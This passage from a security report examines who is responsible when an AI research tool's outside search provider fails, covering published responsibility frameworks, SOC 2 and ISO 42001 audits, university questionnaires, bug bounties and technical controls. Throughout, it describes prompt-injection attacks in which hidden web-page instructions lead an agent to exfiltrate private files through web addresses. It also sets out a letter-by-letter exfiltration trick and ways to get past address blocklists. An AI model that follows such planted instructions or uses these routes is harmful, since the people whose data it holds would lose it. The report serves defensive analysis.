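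Calabresi's idea has limits. Somebody has to estimate the costs, and each company has an incentive to exaggerate its own. The cheapest avoider can also change, for example when a tool maker moves to built-in search and can no longer scan the raw results. And the principle is better at deciding who should take a precaution than at helping the person harmed when nobody took it. If the search provider was the cheapest avoider, the drug company would still have to claim against a company it had never heard of. It seems better to let the drug company claim from the tool maker, and let the tool maker claim from the provider. (The section on contracts and law covers how far either can do so.)

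### What the published schemes assign

A shared responsibility model is a published scheme that assigns each security task to one of the parties that supply or use a system. The idea comes from cloud computing, where, as Security Boulevard explains, the cloud company secures its buildings, machines and basic software, and the customer secures the data and programs it puts on them. Several organisations published schemes or guidance for AI in 2026, but none of these documents gives a search provider a clear set of duties.

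The most detailed guidance is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, which the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved on 26 May 2026. It divides an AI system into five layers: the business that uses the system, the information, the application, the platform and the model. Exactly one party should be accountable for each component of each layer. In responsibility charts, "accountable" means answering for the result and "responsible" means doing the work.

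In CoSAI's terms, the tool maker is an application developer, accountable for "AI plugins and data connections" and "integration security", so it is responsible for the connection to the search API. If it sells the tool as a finished online service, it is also accountable for the documents the tool retrieves. If the drug company built its own tool on a cloud platform, it would share that accountability. If it ran the whole system on rented machines, it alone would be accountable.

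The search provider's role is harder to classify. CoSAI describes eight kinds of party, including a "data provider" that supplies data for training, testing or running AI. A company that sends search results to a research tool arguably fits that description. Data providers are supposed to check the quality of their data, track where it came from and protect privacy. But the charts that assign accountability have no column for them, and the list of evidence that customers should request from each type of vendor omits them.

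AI research tools are also an exception to the rule of one accountable party. The framework ranks systems by how independently they act, and gives "research agents" as its example of the most independent level. At that level, the application developer shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent software. This may well be realistic, but each company can then blame the other, which the rule was meant to prevent.

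CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?*, which announces the framework, recommends asking which layer's controls failed and who is responsible for fixing them, instead of whose fault it is. This question is useful during an incident, but it doesn't cover what the companies owe the drug company afterwards. The framework leaves penalties, liability and remedies to law and contracts.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, addresses the problem with a long list of security measures, the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025). It defines five roles: the company that trains the model, the company that runs the platform connecting models to other software, the company that builds the application, the customer, and the company that supplies the cloud infrastructure. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes an update that has 247 control objectives in 18 areas and indicates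 who owns each. One objective calls for a "service bill of materials", presumably a list of the services inside a product. The drug company could at least learn from such a list that a search provider exists. But a company that only sells search results fits none of the five roles.

The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that the matrix does not fully cover agents that use other organisations' tools. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), released in June, extends the matrix. It maps the matrix's assignments onto ten layers of an agent system and adds an "agent owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. This is close to the captain's responsibility, and it stops the owner from blaming a supplier, provided everyone agrees who the owner is. The Alliance's summary of the model doesn't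 settle whether the owner of a rented research tool is the tool maker that runs it or the drug company that uses it, so each could hold the other responsible.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief published in June 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility. It asks developers to work on defences against prompt injection, and suggests that deployers, the companies that serve agents to users, restrict access, check inputs and keep logs. It leaves users to decide how much to trust an agent with. The brief defines tool providers but assigns them no duties.

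This omission is strange, because the same brief warns that agents may inherit weaknesses from their tools that the AI developer doesn't know about. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends that guidance for each party cover the layers it directly controls. A search provider directly controls its index and logs, so by that standard it should have its own guidance.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes four parts of an agent: the model, the harness (the instructions and limits the model works under), the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. A weakness in any of them can undo good work in the others. A search API would be a tool. Anthropic describes how it protects its own products and asks customers to think carefully about the tools and data they give an agent, but it does not divide responsibility for the four parts among different parties.

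Some readers have assigned owners to the four parts, which Anthropic's account does not do. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, makes the company that trained the model responsible for it and the organisation that deploys the agent responsible for the other three parts. That would make the drug company or the tool maker responsible for a search provider's failures. Pik's company sells software for protecting the deployer's three parts.

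In a letter to NIST, the US standards agency, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that the operator of a remote tool, such as a search API, can change how it behaves after a customer has approved it, and that the agent can't tell. Anthropic says the main defence today is to have a trusted party select tools, and acknowledges that the industry has no shared standard for what counts as secure enough. It asks NIST to describe what tool developers should do by default. A search provider could follow such a standard without waiting for every tool maker to negotiate one.

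### Three failures under the published schemes

The table makes the gaps easier to see by applying the schemes to stolen query logs, a malicious page at the top of the search results, and the hidden instruction that sent out the trial plans.

| Source | Stolen query logs | Malicious top result | Hidden instruction sends out files |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Tool maker accountable for the connection; nobody clearly accountable for the provider's logs | Tool maker accountable for retrieved documents | Each party accountable for its own component |
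| Cloud Security Alliance | Unclear, since a break-in at a supplier is not an action by the agent | Agent owner, for what the agent does with the page | Agent owner |
| Frontier Model Forum | No stated duty for the search provider | Developer strengthens the model; deployer checks inputs | Deployer restricts access; user limits permissions |
| Anthropic | Weakness in the tools; no owner named | Weakness in the tools and the model; no owner named | Weakness in several parts; no owner named |

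#### Stolen query logs

The schemes offer the least help in this case, although it should be the easiest, since the provider's defect caused the harm and only the provider could repair it. They mostly describe duties around the agent, and the break-in happened in another company's storage. A customer could argue that the search provider is one of CoSAI's platform providers, which must secure their systems against intruders. That category covers companies that host, train or run AI models, so the provider could object that it does none of these.

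*What's my role?* lists three ways duties go wrong: nobody has the duty, two parties have it, or the party that has it doesn't know. The schemes don't make anyone responsible for protecting the provider's logs, for example. The provider should be required to protect them and to tell the tool maker promptly about a break-in. The tool maker should tell the drug company, and should be responsible for any unnecessary detail it sent in the queries.

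#### A malicious top result

A malicious page can go unscreened if the search provider assumes that tool makers filter what their models read, while tool makers assume that a commercial search service removes known malware. CoSAI's rule makes the tool maker, not the search provider, accountable for retrieved documents.

Making the tool maker responsible for screening search results is fair only if it can screen them. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the party's other duties. Screening is not achievable when built-in search hides the raw results from the tool maker, so in that case the duty should move to the model company or the search provider.

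When the tool maker does receive the results, the two companies can split the work as proposed in the section on harmful content. The provider would flag known malware sites, and the tool maker would guard against plausible false claims. The tool maker can also show the analyst the source of each claim. After a bad result, the provider should correct its index, and the tool maker should find and flag the reports that relied on the page.

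#### A hidden instruction that sends out private files

CoSAI works through a similar case, in which a prompt injection makes a company's chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses, and the platform provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate. The application developer should have limited the chatbot's access to the data and checked its inputs, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot should have decided which data it could reach.

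This division would help the drug company and the tool maker a good deal, but it doesn't cover the retrieval service that carried the trial plans to the attacker. It also assigns responsibility for individual components, while the fault came from how they worked together. The tool maker should test the combination if it sells the product with the file connection included, and the drug company should test it if it connected the parts itself.

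The Copilot flaw left open the harder question of who should prevent the harm when an outside search provider keeps fetching pictures from the addresses it receives because other customers need the feature. The tool maker should, because the provider sees only an ordinary request for a picture, while the tool maker knows when its tool holds private files and can block requests to the service at those times.

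This assumes that the tool maker knows about the feature. If the provider never documented that its service fetches addresses found in requests, the tool maker had no reason to block them. The provider could easily have added a sentence to the documentation, so in that case much of the responsibility should move back to the provider.

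## How security assessments treat outside search services

The drug company could have asked about the search provider before it adopted the research tool. Large customers usually want evidence that a supplier is secure, such as an audit report, a certificate or a completed questionnaire. Each assessment covers only certain systems, promises and dates, so even a careful assessor won't find a flaw outside that scope.

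An auditor who examines only the tool maker's own systems can find out whether too many employees can read the search API key, but not whether the search provider left a server open. A second auditor who examined the provider would probably find the open server. Both could still miss the flaw that lets a hidden instruction make the tool send out the drug company's trial plans, because that flaw involves both systems. To find it, someone has to connect files to the tool, show it a malicious page and watch what it does.

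### The SOC 2 report

Business customers, especially in the US, often ask for a SOC 2 report. In it, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, which are measures such as encrypting stored data or checking each quarter who can read it. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets the criteria under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others.

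A type 2 report is the more demanding kind. According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), it contains the company's description of its system, a written statement by its management, the auditor's opinion, and the auditor's tests and their results. It covers how well the controls worked over a period, often a year, while a type 1 report covers only their design on one date.

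The auditor checks whether the tool maker's controls meet the commitments it has made to customers, such as a promise to encrypt the analyst's questions. If the tool maker never promised to screen search results for malware, the auditor may have nothing to check on that subject, and the report can be clean even though the tool reads whatever the search API returns.

In SOC 2, a supplier whose controls a company relies on is called a subservice organisation, and the audited company can deal with it in two ways. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves the supplier's controls out of the examination. The company must still describe what the supplier does, what kinds of controls it expects the supplier to have, and how it monitors the supplier. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests the controls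 at both companies and gives an opinion that covers both.

A carve-out report therefore depends partly on controls the auditor did not test. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* divides these controls into those the supplier should operate and those the customer should operate. The examples in this table are invented.

| Name in the report | Who operates the control | Example for a research tool | Tested in a carve-out audit? |
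|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own controls | Tool maker | Few employees can read the search API key | Yes |
| Complementary subservice organisation controls | Search provider | Few employees can read the query logs | No |
| Complementary user entity controls | Drug company | Somebody closes the accounts of staff who leave | No |

The inclusive method would tell the drug company more, but few companies use it, according to Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a guide for companies preparing for an audit. The audit firm Schellman suggests carving a supplier out when the company can't be sure of its full cooperation. A search provider with hundreds of tool makers as customers has little reason to open its offices to each one's auditor.

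The tool maker might also classify the search provider as an ordinary vendor, not a subservice organisation. Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide for accountants, explains that a vendor is a subservice organisation only if the company needs the vendor's controls to meet its own commitments. A tool maker that had promised to keep the analyst's questions confidential would find it hard to argue that it doesn't need the controls of a search provider that receives thirty rewritten versions of them. If the argument succeeded, the report might not mention the search provider. That would be worse for the drug company than a carve-out, because the drug company wouldn't know there was anything to follow up.

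### Reading a clean report

Suppose the tool maker provides a type 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026. The auditor's opinion is unqualified (clean), but the report carves out the search provider, which left its query logs on an open server in March 2026. The opinion is still correct because it did not cover the provider.

The drug company learns from the report that the tool maker's own controls worked and that the tool maker expects the provider to restrict access to query logs. The second point is an untested assumption, though it is easy to mistake for a finding. The part on monitoring is more useful because the auditor tested it. For example, if the tool maker's control is to read the provider's SOC 2 report every year, the auditor checked that someone at the tool maker had read it.

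The drug company should next find out what the provider's report contains. Schellman recommends asking whether the supplier's opinion was unqualified, whether the auditor noted problems that affect the service, and whether the supplier's report relies on controls that its own customers must operate. For example, the provider's report might rely on customers, in this case the tool maker, to switch on zero data retention. If the tool maker left the setting off, both companies could have clean reports while the provider kept six weeks of the analyst's queries.

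The provider's report also covers only a fixed period. If the latest one covers calendar year 2025, no auditor has examined the provider for March 2026. If the provider buys its results from an upstream engine, its report may carve out that engine in turn.

The drug company may have difficulty getting the provider's SOC 2 report. The Department of Labor comparison notes that these reports are for parties that know enough about the system to understand them, such as customers, prospective customers and business partners exposed to its risks. The drug company is not the provider's customer, so it would probably have to ask through the tool maker. In financial audits, PCAOB's *AI 18*, an interpretation from the US regulator of company auditors, allows a customer's auditor to seek information about a supplier's supplier through the companies in between, visit it, or ask another auditor to do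 the work. A large drug company could negotiate a similar arrangement, but a small customer probably couldn't.

Carve-outs are optional. The AICPA also has an examination called SOC for Cybersecurity, in which management is responsible for, and must describe, every control in its security programme, including those that another company operates. Anyone may read the report, but it covers a whole organisation's security programme, so it may contain less detail about one research tool.

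### The supplier controls in ISO/IEC 42001

A tool maker may also present a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Certification auditors check that the company has suitable procedures and follows them, but they do not certify that the product is secure.

Two of the standard's controls are relevant to search providers. Control 10.2 covers the allocation of responsibilities. According to Aviso Consultancy's *10.2 Allocating Responsibilities*, the organisation should document every party involved in the AI system's life cycle and determine what each is responsible for. Control 10.3 covers suppliers, and Cyberday's *A.10.3* paraphrases it as a duty to check any service, product or component bought for an AI system against the organisation's own standards for responsible AI.

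This wording plainly covers a search API, which the tool maker buys as a service for an AI system. It also covers a provider that the tool maker did not choose. If the tool runs on Claude in Google's cloud, the tool maker should still document that Anthropic selects the search company that receives the queries. Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 Vendor Governance* goes further and takes the standard to mean that accountability never transfers to a supplier. That would defeat the tool maker's defence from the previous section, though it is a consultancy's interpretation of a voluntary standard.

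NIST has matched the two controls to items in its AI risk framework. One item covers policies on third-party risks. Another covers contingency plans for failures in third-party data or AI systems, but only those the organisation considers high-risk. A tool maker might well not consider web search high-risk, and then it would need no plan for an outage at the search provider.

The main weakness is that the tool maker checks its supplier against its own standards. If those standards require only a privacy policy, any provider that has one passes. A company may also omit a control if it can justify doing so. The certificate doesn't include the standards or any supplier's result, so the drug company should ask to see the search provider's entry in the tool maker's list of responsibilities. If there is no entry, the drug company can learn nothing about search from the certificate.

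### A university's questionnaire

If a university laboratory that works with the drug company wants the same research tool, the university's security office will probably ask the tool maker for a completed HECVAT. This questionnaire is described in the *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* from EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education. The University of Massachusetts requires a HECVAT from every supplier whose product uses AI. The current version has 321 questions, 32 of them about AI, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025).

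The question that applies most directly to search providers is from the previous version, quoted by SaltyCloud as "Will institutional data be shared with or hosted by any third parties?" A third party is any company that the supplier doesn't wholly own, so a search provider is one. The tool maker could still answer no if it believed that search queries were not institutional data, but that would be hard to defend because the instructions define data broadly. The definition, included in a form completed by Cursive Technology (2025), which sells software for verifying authorship, also covers metadata. On the same form, suppliers are asked to show how data flows through all components of the system. An accurate diagram for the research tool would show queries going to the search provider, unless the tool uses built-in search and the tool maker's diagram ends at the model company.

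Some of the newer questions also cover the provider. The titles and wording here follow HECVAT Pro, an unofficial guide, so the official text may be broader or narrower. *Third-Party Security Assessments* covers whether the supplier examines other companies' security before sharing data with them. *AI Supply Chain Risk Management* covers plans for outside AI tools and APIs that have a security problem, go offline or change their terms, which would include the loss of the Bing Search APIs. *Limiting Multiple LLM Plugin Calls* covers limits on how many tools one request can set off in a chain. This third question carries twice the weight of the other two and is the most likely to expose a joint fault, since stealing the trial plans takes such a chain.

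A question about contracts could miss the search provider. HECVAT Pro's *Third-Party AI Data Agreements* describes the question as asking for agreements with AI providers to protect the customer's data, and gives OpenAI, Google and AWS as examples. A company that returns a list of links is not obviously an AI provider, so the tool maker could truthfully report an agreement with its model company without mentioning that it accepted the search provider's standard terms online.

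None of these questions covers how long the search provider keeps queries, whether it resells another engine's results, whether it marks known malware, or what the tool does when a search fails. The HECVAT has a question about detecting harmful inputs, but a supplier could easily take "inputs" to mean what users type and not what web pages contain. The university would have to ask about all of this separately.

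The way universities use the form can widen the gaps. Suppliers fill it in themselves, and they see the AI questions only if they declare that the product uses AI. They need to complete it only once a year, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025), but a tool maker can change search providers in an afternoon. EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* explains how evaluators can leave whole categories out of the score. Some universities also ask for a SOC 2 report. The University of Memphis' *Vendor Security Privacy Review Template* requests either a type 2 report or a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, a security standard. A university that relied on a SOC 2 report would also be accepting its carve-outs.

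The University of Memphis template also has its own, more direct questionnaire, which asks which subcontractors have access to the university's data and how the supplier oversees them. But a supplier that has already completed the current HECVAT may skip it.

### Two assessments of web search

Unique AI's *Security Risk Assessment* is unusual because it covers only web search and is public. Unique sells an AI platform to other organisations, and its web search feature can use Google, Bing, Brave, Jina, Tavily, Firecrawl, Google's Vertex AI or a service of the customer's choice. The company rates four risks.

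| Risk | Score out of 10 | Main reason for the score | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loops of searches | 2 | The model gets at most ten rounds of tool use | Slow or expensive answers |
| Prompt injection | 3 | The software cleans, shortens and mixes text from many pages, and the tool can only return text | A misleading answer |
| Access to the customer's internal documents | 1 | The search code has no connection to them | A future change to the code |
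| Uncontrolled crawling | 3 | The tool fetches single pages and never follows links | The model can request private network addresses |

Unique does not explain how it arrived at the numbers, and it reports no attack tests, so the scores are judgements based on the design. Some of the judgements are well founded. A hard limit on rounds does prevent endless loops. The company also names the request-forgery problem that affected Local Deep Research, and explains how to fix it. The customer has to do most of the fixing, though. By default the list of blocked addresses covers only PDF files, and Unique asks the customer to add private network addresses and check that its firewalls restrict outgoing traffic. A customer that ignored this advice would have a higher risk than the 3 suggests. (Blocking PDFs removes one way to hide instructions, but the drug company would also lose many trial reports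 and patents.)

The score for prompt injection depends on two arguments. One is that a single bad page has little influence when diluted by text from many others. Dong and colleagues' findings make this doubtful, because one fake page among six search results usually misled GPT-4.1-mini. Their agents were harder to mislead when given more results, so dilution helps, but much less than Unique implies.

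Unique also argues that the worst outcome is a "degraded or misleading text answer". For an analyst who wants to know whether a rival's compound harms the liver, a misleading answer is a serious failure. The argument also seems to overlook a way to steal data. In two of the feature's three modes, the model can ask the tool to open any web address, and it can search the customer's internal documents in the same turn. A malicious page could therefore trick the model into sending the trial plans to an attacker as part of a web address. Unique gives the third risk a score of 1 because the two search functions share no code, but the model can pass data from one to the other. Sending all traffic through a company proxy that allows only approved sites might prevent this, and Unique supports this as an option. Blocking private network addresses wouldn't help, since the attacker's server is on the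 public internet.

Nobody has shown that this attack works on Unique's platform, and a good model might refuse the instruction. The problem is that Unique assessed the search tool by itself, and the weakness appears only when the tool runs alongside another one.

The search providers are outside the boundary too. Unique says that web content doesn't stay in its memory after each request, but doesn't say how long Tavily or Brave keeps the query. It describes an optional filter that removes sensitive personal data from incoming pages, but none for outgoing queries.

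The security company Snyk uses a much cruder method: automated audits of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an AI agent a new ability. In an audit on 27 May 2026, Snyk rated a skill called "web-search" a medium risk because it fetches public web pages through Tavily or Exa and passes their text to the model. Snyk put the risk of exposure at 0.95. On 29 March, it had given the same warning, with a figure of 0.80, to another skill of the same name that searches the open web.

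Snyk's warning is correct, since both skills let strangers' text reach the model. But every skill that searches the web does that, so the warning can't help anyone choose between two of them. A customer who replaced Tavily with a different search API would presumably get the same warning. Neither audit mentions a malicious page returned by Tavily or Exa, or any flaw in either service.

Snyk's "medium" and Unique's 3 out of 10 measure different aspects of the danger of web search, so they don't conflict. Snyk checks whether untrusted text can get in, while Unique estimates how much harm that text could do afterwards. The drug company needs to know both, and also what happens to its queries, which neither assessment covers.

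### Reporting a flaw

Outside researchers find many of the flaws that audits miss. Companies encourage them with bug bounty programs, which pay for reports of flaws and specify what researchers may test.

Bug bounty rules usually exclude other companies' systems. When OpenAI launched its bounty in April 2023, it welcomed reports of its own confidential information exposed through outside services such as Google Workspace, but did not authorise researchers to test those services. OpenAI can't give anyone permission to attack another company's servers, and a researcher who did so without that company's permission might be breaking the law.

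A company can exclude a supplier's systems and still accept some reports that involve the supplier. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would pay for critical flaws that directly affect its online services, even if the faulty code belongs to somebody else. Under a similar rule, a researcher who found a flaw that exposed a tool's users could report it to the tool maker and be paid, without first working out whether the faulty code belonged to the tool maker or its search provider.

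Joint faults are harder to report because each recipient can see the problem as someone else's. If a researcher found a way to steal the trial plans, the retrieval service might reply that fetching addresses is what it sells, and the model company might reply that its bounty doesn't cover prompt injection. This can happen even within one company. In October 2025 Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported that a hidden instruction could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, through an address that Claude was allowed to contact. Anthropic's bounty programme closed the report within about an hour because it considered the flaw a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. Five days later Anthropic told him that such flaws were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake.

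The tool maker is the best first recipient of a report on the theft of the trial plans, because it can stop the tool from opening new addresses after reading private files. The retrieval service should get a copy, since its other customers may have the same problem. If the companies disagree about who should act, the researcher can ask the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to mediate, as it does when a flaw involves several suppliers.

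Customers usually learn about flaws from the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a number. This works well for software that people install. Users of Local Deep Research, for example, could look up its flaw, compare version numbers and update. Firecrawl's flaw of December 2024 is also in the catalogue, and people who ran the open-source version needed the information because they had to update their own copies.

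When a search API exists only as a hosted service, the provider can repair a flaw for everyone without customers having to do anything. The CVE programme used to exclude most flaws of this kind. It now accepts them and has a label for such products, but a provider can still repair a flaw without publishing anything. Since June 2024, Microsoft has chosen to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install, as it did for the Copilot flaw that Varonis found.

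A search provider with no entries in the catalogue may therefore have had no flaws, or may have fixed them without disclosing them. Outside scans like Black Kite's can't detect unpublished flaws in the provider's own code either. The catalogue also wouldn't normally record the theft of the analyst's queries from an open server, because it lists product flaws, not company break-ins.

### Whether suppliers belong inside the boundary

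A tool maker has good reasons to leave a search provider's internal systems out of its assessment. It has no right to let anyone into them. If 300 tool makers used one provider and each had it audited, the provider would spend much of its time answering auditors about the same servers, when one good audit could serve everybody. Stating the exclusion is also more honest than giving an opinion based on a few documents that the provider chose to send.

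One argument against excluding outside search services from an audit is that it gives companies an incentive to buy search rather than run it. A company that runs its own search index has to let the auditor test it. If the company buys search instead, the audit covers less and the report may look just as good, even though queries now go to more places. Customers who read only the auditor's opinion won't notice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* asks customers to confirm that their procurement policies and contracts state audit requirements for vendors, and its *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises them to check a provider's audit report for gaps that matter to their own use. This is sound advice, but it leaves the work to customers, who know the least about the supply chain.

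The stronger objection is that excluding the search provider from an assessment often excludes the tool's connection to it as well. The tool maker's auditor checks the system only up to the point where the query leaves, and the provider's auditor checks only what happens after it arrives, so neither has to ask whether the query needed to mention a poorly soluble tablet, or what the model may do after reading the results. Those are decisions about the tool maker's own product, so the arguments about permission and duplicated audits don't apply to them.

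An assessor can test a tool's connection to a search provider without testing the provider's own systems. The assessor could load the tool with invented trial plans, ask it ordinary questions and read the queries it sends. Putting a hidden instruction on a page of the assessor's own website would show whether the tool leaks the plans. Cancelling the search key halfway through a report would show whether the tool discloses that its searches have failed. The tool maker can authorise all these tests itself, but if the tool uses built-in search that hides the queries, the assessor would need the model company's help with the first test.

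## Technical controls on the search connection

If the assessor finds the invented trial plans in both a search query and the log of the assessor's website, the tool maker has to change how the tool uses search. The tool maker can start by keeping confidential text out of search queries, so that the search provider can't leak that text.

### Rewriting a revealing query

The tool maker is usually best placed to remove sensitive words from queries, because its software writes them. If the tool uses the model company's built-in search, that company's platform sends the queries, so the tool maker may only be able to instruct the model to leave sensitive words out.

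If the tool has read in the drug company's files that the company's tablet dissolves badly, it could word its search for a remedy in at least three ways.

| Query | What a reader of the log learns | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| protein X inhibitor poorly soluble once-daily tablet formulation | Somebody is making a tablet against protein X, and it dissolves badly | Most specific; might find a rival's patent on the same problem |
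| poorly soluble inhibitor once-daily tablet formulation | Somebody has a tablet that dissolves badly | Much the same advice, but probably without the rival's patent |
| formulation methods for poorly soluble oral drugs | Almost nothing, since a pharmacy student could have typed it | General reviews, from which the model must pick what suits this tablet |

The second version probably offers the best balance between useful results and confidentiality. How to make a tablet dissolve depends mostly on the compound's chemistry, so the protein's name adds little to the search and reveals the most. The effects in the last column are guesses, but the tool maker could check them by running both wordings on old questions with known answers.

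Rewriting the query is less effective if the tool sends it in the same burst as five others that name protein X, because anyone who reads the log can link them. To prevent this, the tool would have to send the query at another time or to another provider.

Some queries become useless when sensitive terms are removed, such as "Protein X inhibitor liver enzymes phase 2" without the protein's name. The tool could instead search more broadly for liver problems in trials for the disease and pick out the relevant ones itself. It could also download a public trial registry and search the copy locally, so that no query leaves its own machines, but the copy would need regular updating.

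Another option is to send decoy queries. If the tool sends the same query about nine other proteins, someone who reads the log once has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the right one, and the tool maker pays for ten times as many searches. The decoys must also stay the same for six weeks, because if the tool picks nine new proteins each time, protein X will be the only one that appears every time.

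A list of forbidden words, enforced in code, reliably blocks the company's name and its compound codes, but not paraphrases. A model can catch some paraphrases but will miss others, so a careful tool maker would use both the list and a model.

### Keeping private files away from web search

The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to stop any one agent from having all three of Willison's ingredients for data theft: private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains the underlying problem in terms of trust zones, such as the user's files and the open web. Each tool an agent can use moves data between zones, and weak controls allow transfers that nobody intended.

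For the drug company, this could mean splitting the analyst's work in two. One agent searches the web, without access to any files, and writes a report on the rivals. A second agent then reads that report and the company's files, without access to the web, and compares the compounds. If the first agent reads a hidden instruction to steal the trial plans, it has no plans to steal. The instruction might survive in the report and reach the second agent, which does have the plans but can't send them anywhere. (The tool maker must also stop the final answer from loading images, and make the analyst's screen show the full address of any link, because either could carry data out.)

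The drawback is that the second agent can't look anything up. If it finds in the files that the tablet dissolves badly, it has to tell the analyst, who then decides whether to search for a remedy and how to word the query. This is slower, but it means that someone who knows what is secret decides what to reveal. A customer can set this up without the tool maker's help by using one product for public search and another for its own files.

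### Limiting what a stolen key can do

A tool maker should keep its search key on its own servers and not expose it to the browser or the model. If the provider allows it, the maker should also restrict the key to search requests from those servers and set a spending limit, so that someone who stole the key could do little with it.

A tool maker can replace a leaked key without breaking its programs if the old and new keys both work for a short time. Firecrawl's *Threat Protection*, the documentation for its address-blocking feature, describes this method for customers who connect an account at the security company Zscaler. Zscaler accepts two active secrets at once, so a customer can move its programs to the new one before cancelling the old one. Firecrawl also tells customers to give the connection a role that covers only Zscaler's website categories.

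A separate key for each customer would limit the damage further, because a thief who stole one key could not read other customers' past queries or use up their allowances. But separate keys would also sort the provider's logs by customer, making the drug company's queries easier to pick out. A tool maker more worried about the provider's logs than about stolen keys might reasonably keep one shared key and rotate it often.

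### Restricting which pages the tool can open

The strictest rule is a list of approved domains. The drug company might allow only trial registries, patent offices, drug regulators and fifty medical journals. A hidden instruction on an approved site could still mislead the tool. But the tool couldn't send trial plans to a server outside the list unless an approved site fetched addresses on request, as Bing did in the Copilot flaw. The analyst would lose access to the rivals' own press releases and any journal left off the list.

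Firecrawl's other checks never block a domain on its whitelist. The name "whitelist" can mislead, because adding a journal doesn't restrict the tool to that journal. If someone later breaks into the journal's site, the other checks still won't block it.

A looser rule lets the tool open any page that a public index already contains. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers block automatic visits to all other addresses. An address with the drug company's trial plans added to the end is new, so no index lists it and the tool won't open it. The rule also blocks new pages and many that a website creates on request, such as database search results.

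An attacker could still get around this control slowly. They could publish 26 ordinary pages, one for each letter, wait for a search engine to index them, and then instruct the model to spell out the secret by opening the page for each letter in turn. A 100-letter sentence would take 100 visits, so limiting visits per site would stop most of this.

Firecrawl's Lockdown Mode returns only pages the service has already stored and never contacts a website, according to Nulty (2026) in *What Is Prompt Injection?*, a guide that Firecrawl published. If the service has no stored copy, it returns an error. This stops an attacker from receiving data through the web addresses a tool requests, a route Nulty admits is open in normal use. Firecrawl still receives each address, so a leak there could expose any trial plans the address contains.

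Whoever runs the fetching software should also block private network addresses, to prevent request forgery. A simple list of forbidden addresses isn't enough, for a few reasons:

- The same address has several spellings. Software may read the number 167772161 as the private address 10.0.0.1.
- An attacker can point an innocent-looking domain name at a private address, so the check has to come after the software looks up the name.
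- A permitted page can redirect the software to a forbidden one.

Firecrawl says it converts addresses to a standard form before comparing them with a customer's lists, and checks again after each redirect. When customers run Firecrawl themselves, their firewall should also block outgoing connections that the tool doesn't need. Willison (2026) gives the same advice for coding agents, and adds that passwords and cloud credentials should stay where the agent can't reach them.

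### What a provider can screen

Search providers ought to check their results against public lists of known malware sites, as argued earlier. Firecrawl's Threat Protection does this, but it is off by default and available only to enterprise customers who ask for it. In normal mode, it checks each address against Google Web Risk, a list of pages associated with malware, phishing and unwanted software. It removes blocked pages from search results and records each decision if the customer has set up audit logging.

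The check costs two credits per address, credits being Firecrawl's billing unit. Thirty searches with ten results each would add as many as 600 credits to the price of the analyst's report. Firecrawl says that it completes most checks using its own copy of the list, so the addresses rarely leave its systems.

The customer must also decide what happens when the checking service is down. Firecrawl blocks the request by default, which is safer, but an analyst could then mistake the outage for a search that found nothing.

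This feature can catch a page only after somebody has reported it. Firecrawl's second feature, checkPromptInjection, runs when a customer asks Firecrawl to extract data from a page into set fields, such as a drug's name and dose. A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) checks the page's text for injected instructions, and Firecrawl withholds the result if the classifier finds any. Nulty says the check costs four extra credits and causes no delay because the classifier runs alongside the extraction.

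The classifier would be of little use to the analyst's tool because, as Nulty notes, it doesn't run on search results, which Firecrawl returns as ordinary text. For the classifier to run, the tool maker would have to fetch each page again as an extraction. Even then, it would let false claims through because it detects only instructions.

Nulty gives no figures for how many attacks the classifier catches or how many harmless pages it blocks. The vendor's own descriptions of both features are good evidence of what a customer can switch on, but they don't show how well the features work.

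### Judging a page by its address

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models as filters that judge a web address without opening the page. The researchers built 61,845 addresses by adding reassuring words around the domain names of real malicious websites, such as a path that reads "this-is-a-popular-food-delivery-service". They asked the models whether to accept each address. Depending on the model, 32.9% to 99.9% of the attacks succeeded.

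The researchers built their filter, URLGuard, from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a small, old model that accepted almost everything before training. They trained it on 280 web addresses, half of them harmless, each with a written reason for the verdict. All the malicious examples imitated shopping services, and they then tested the filter on other subjects.

| Subject of the fake address | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
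|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 0% |
| Parcel tracking | 96% | 0% |
| Job search | 98% | 1% |
| Food delivery | 94% | 5% |
| Concerts | 100% | 14% |
| Music | 100% | 61% |

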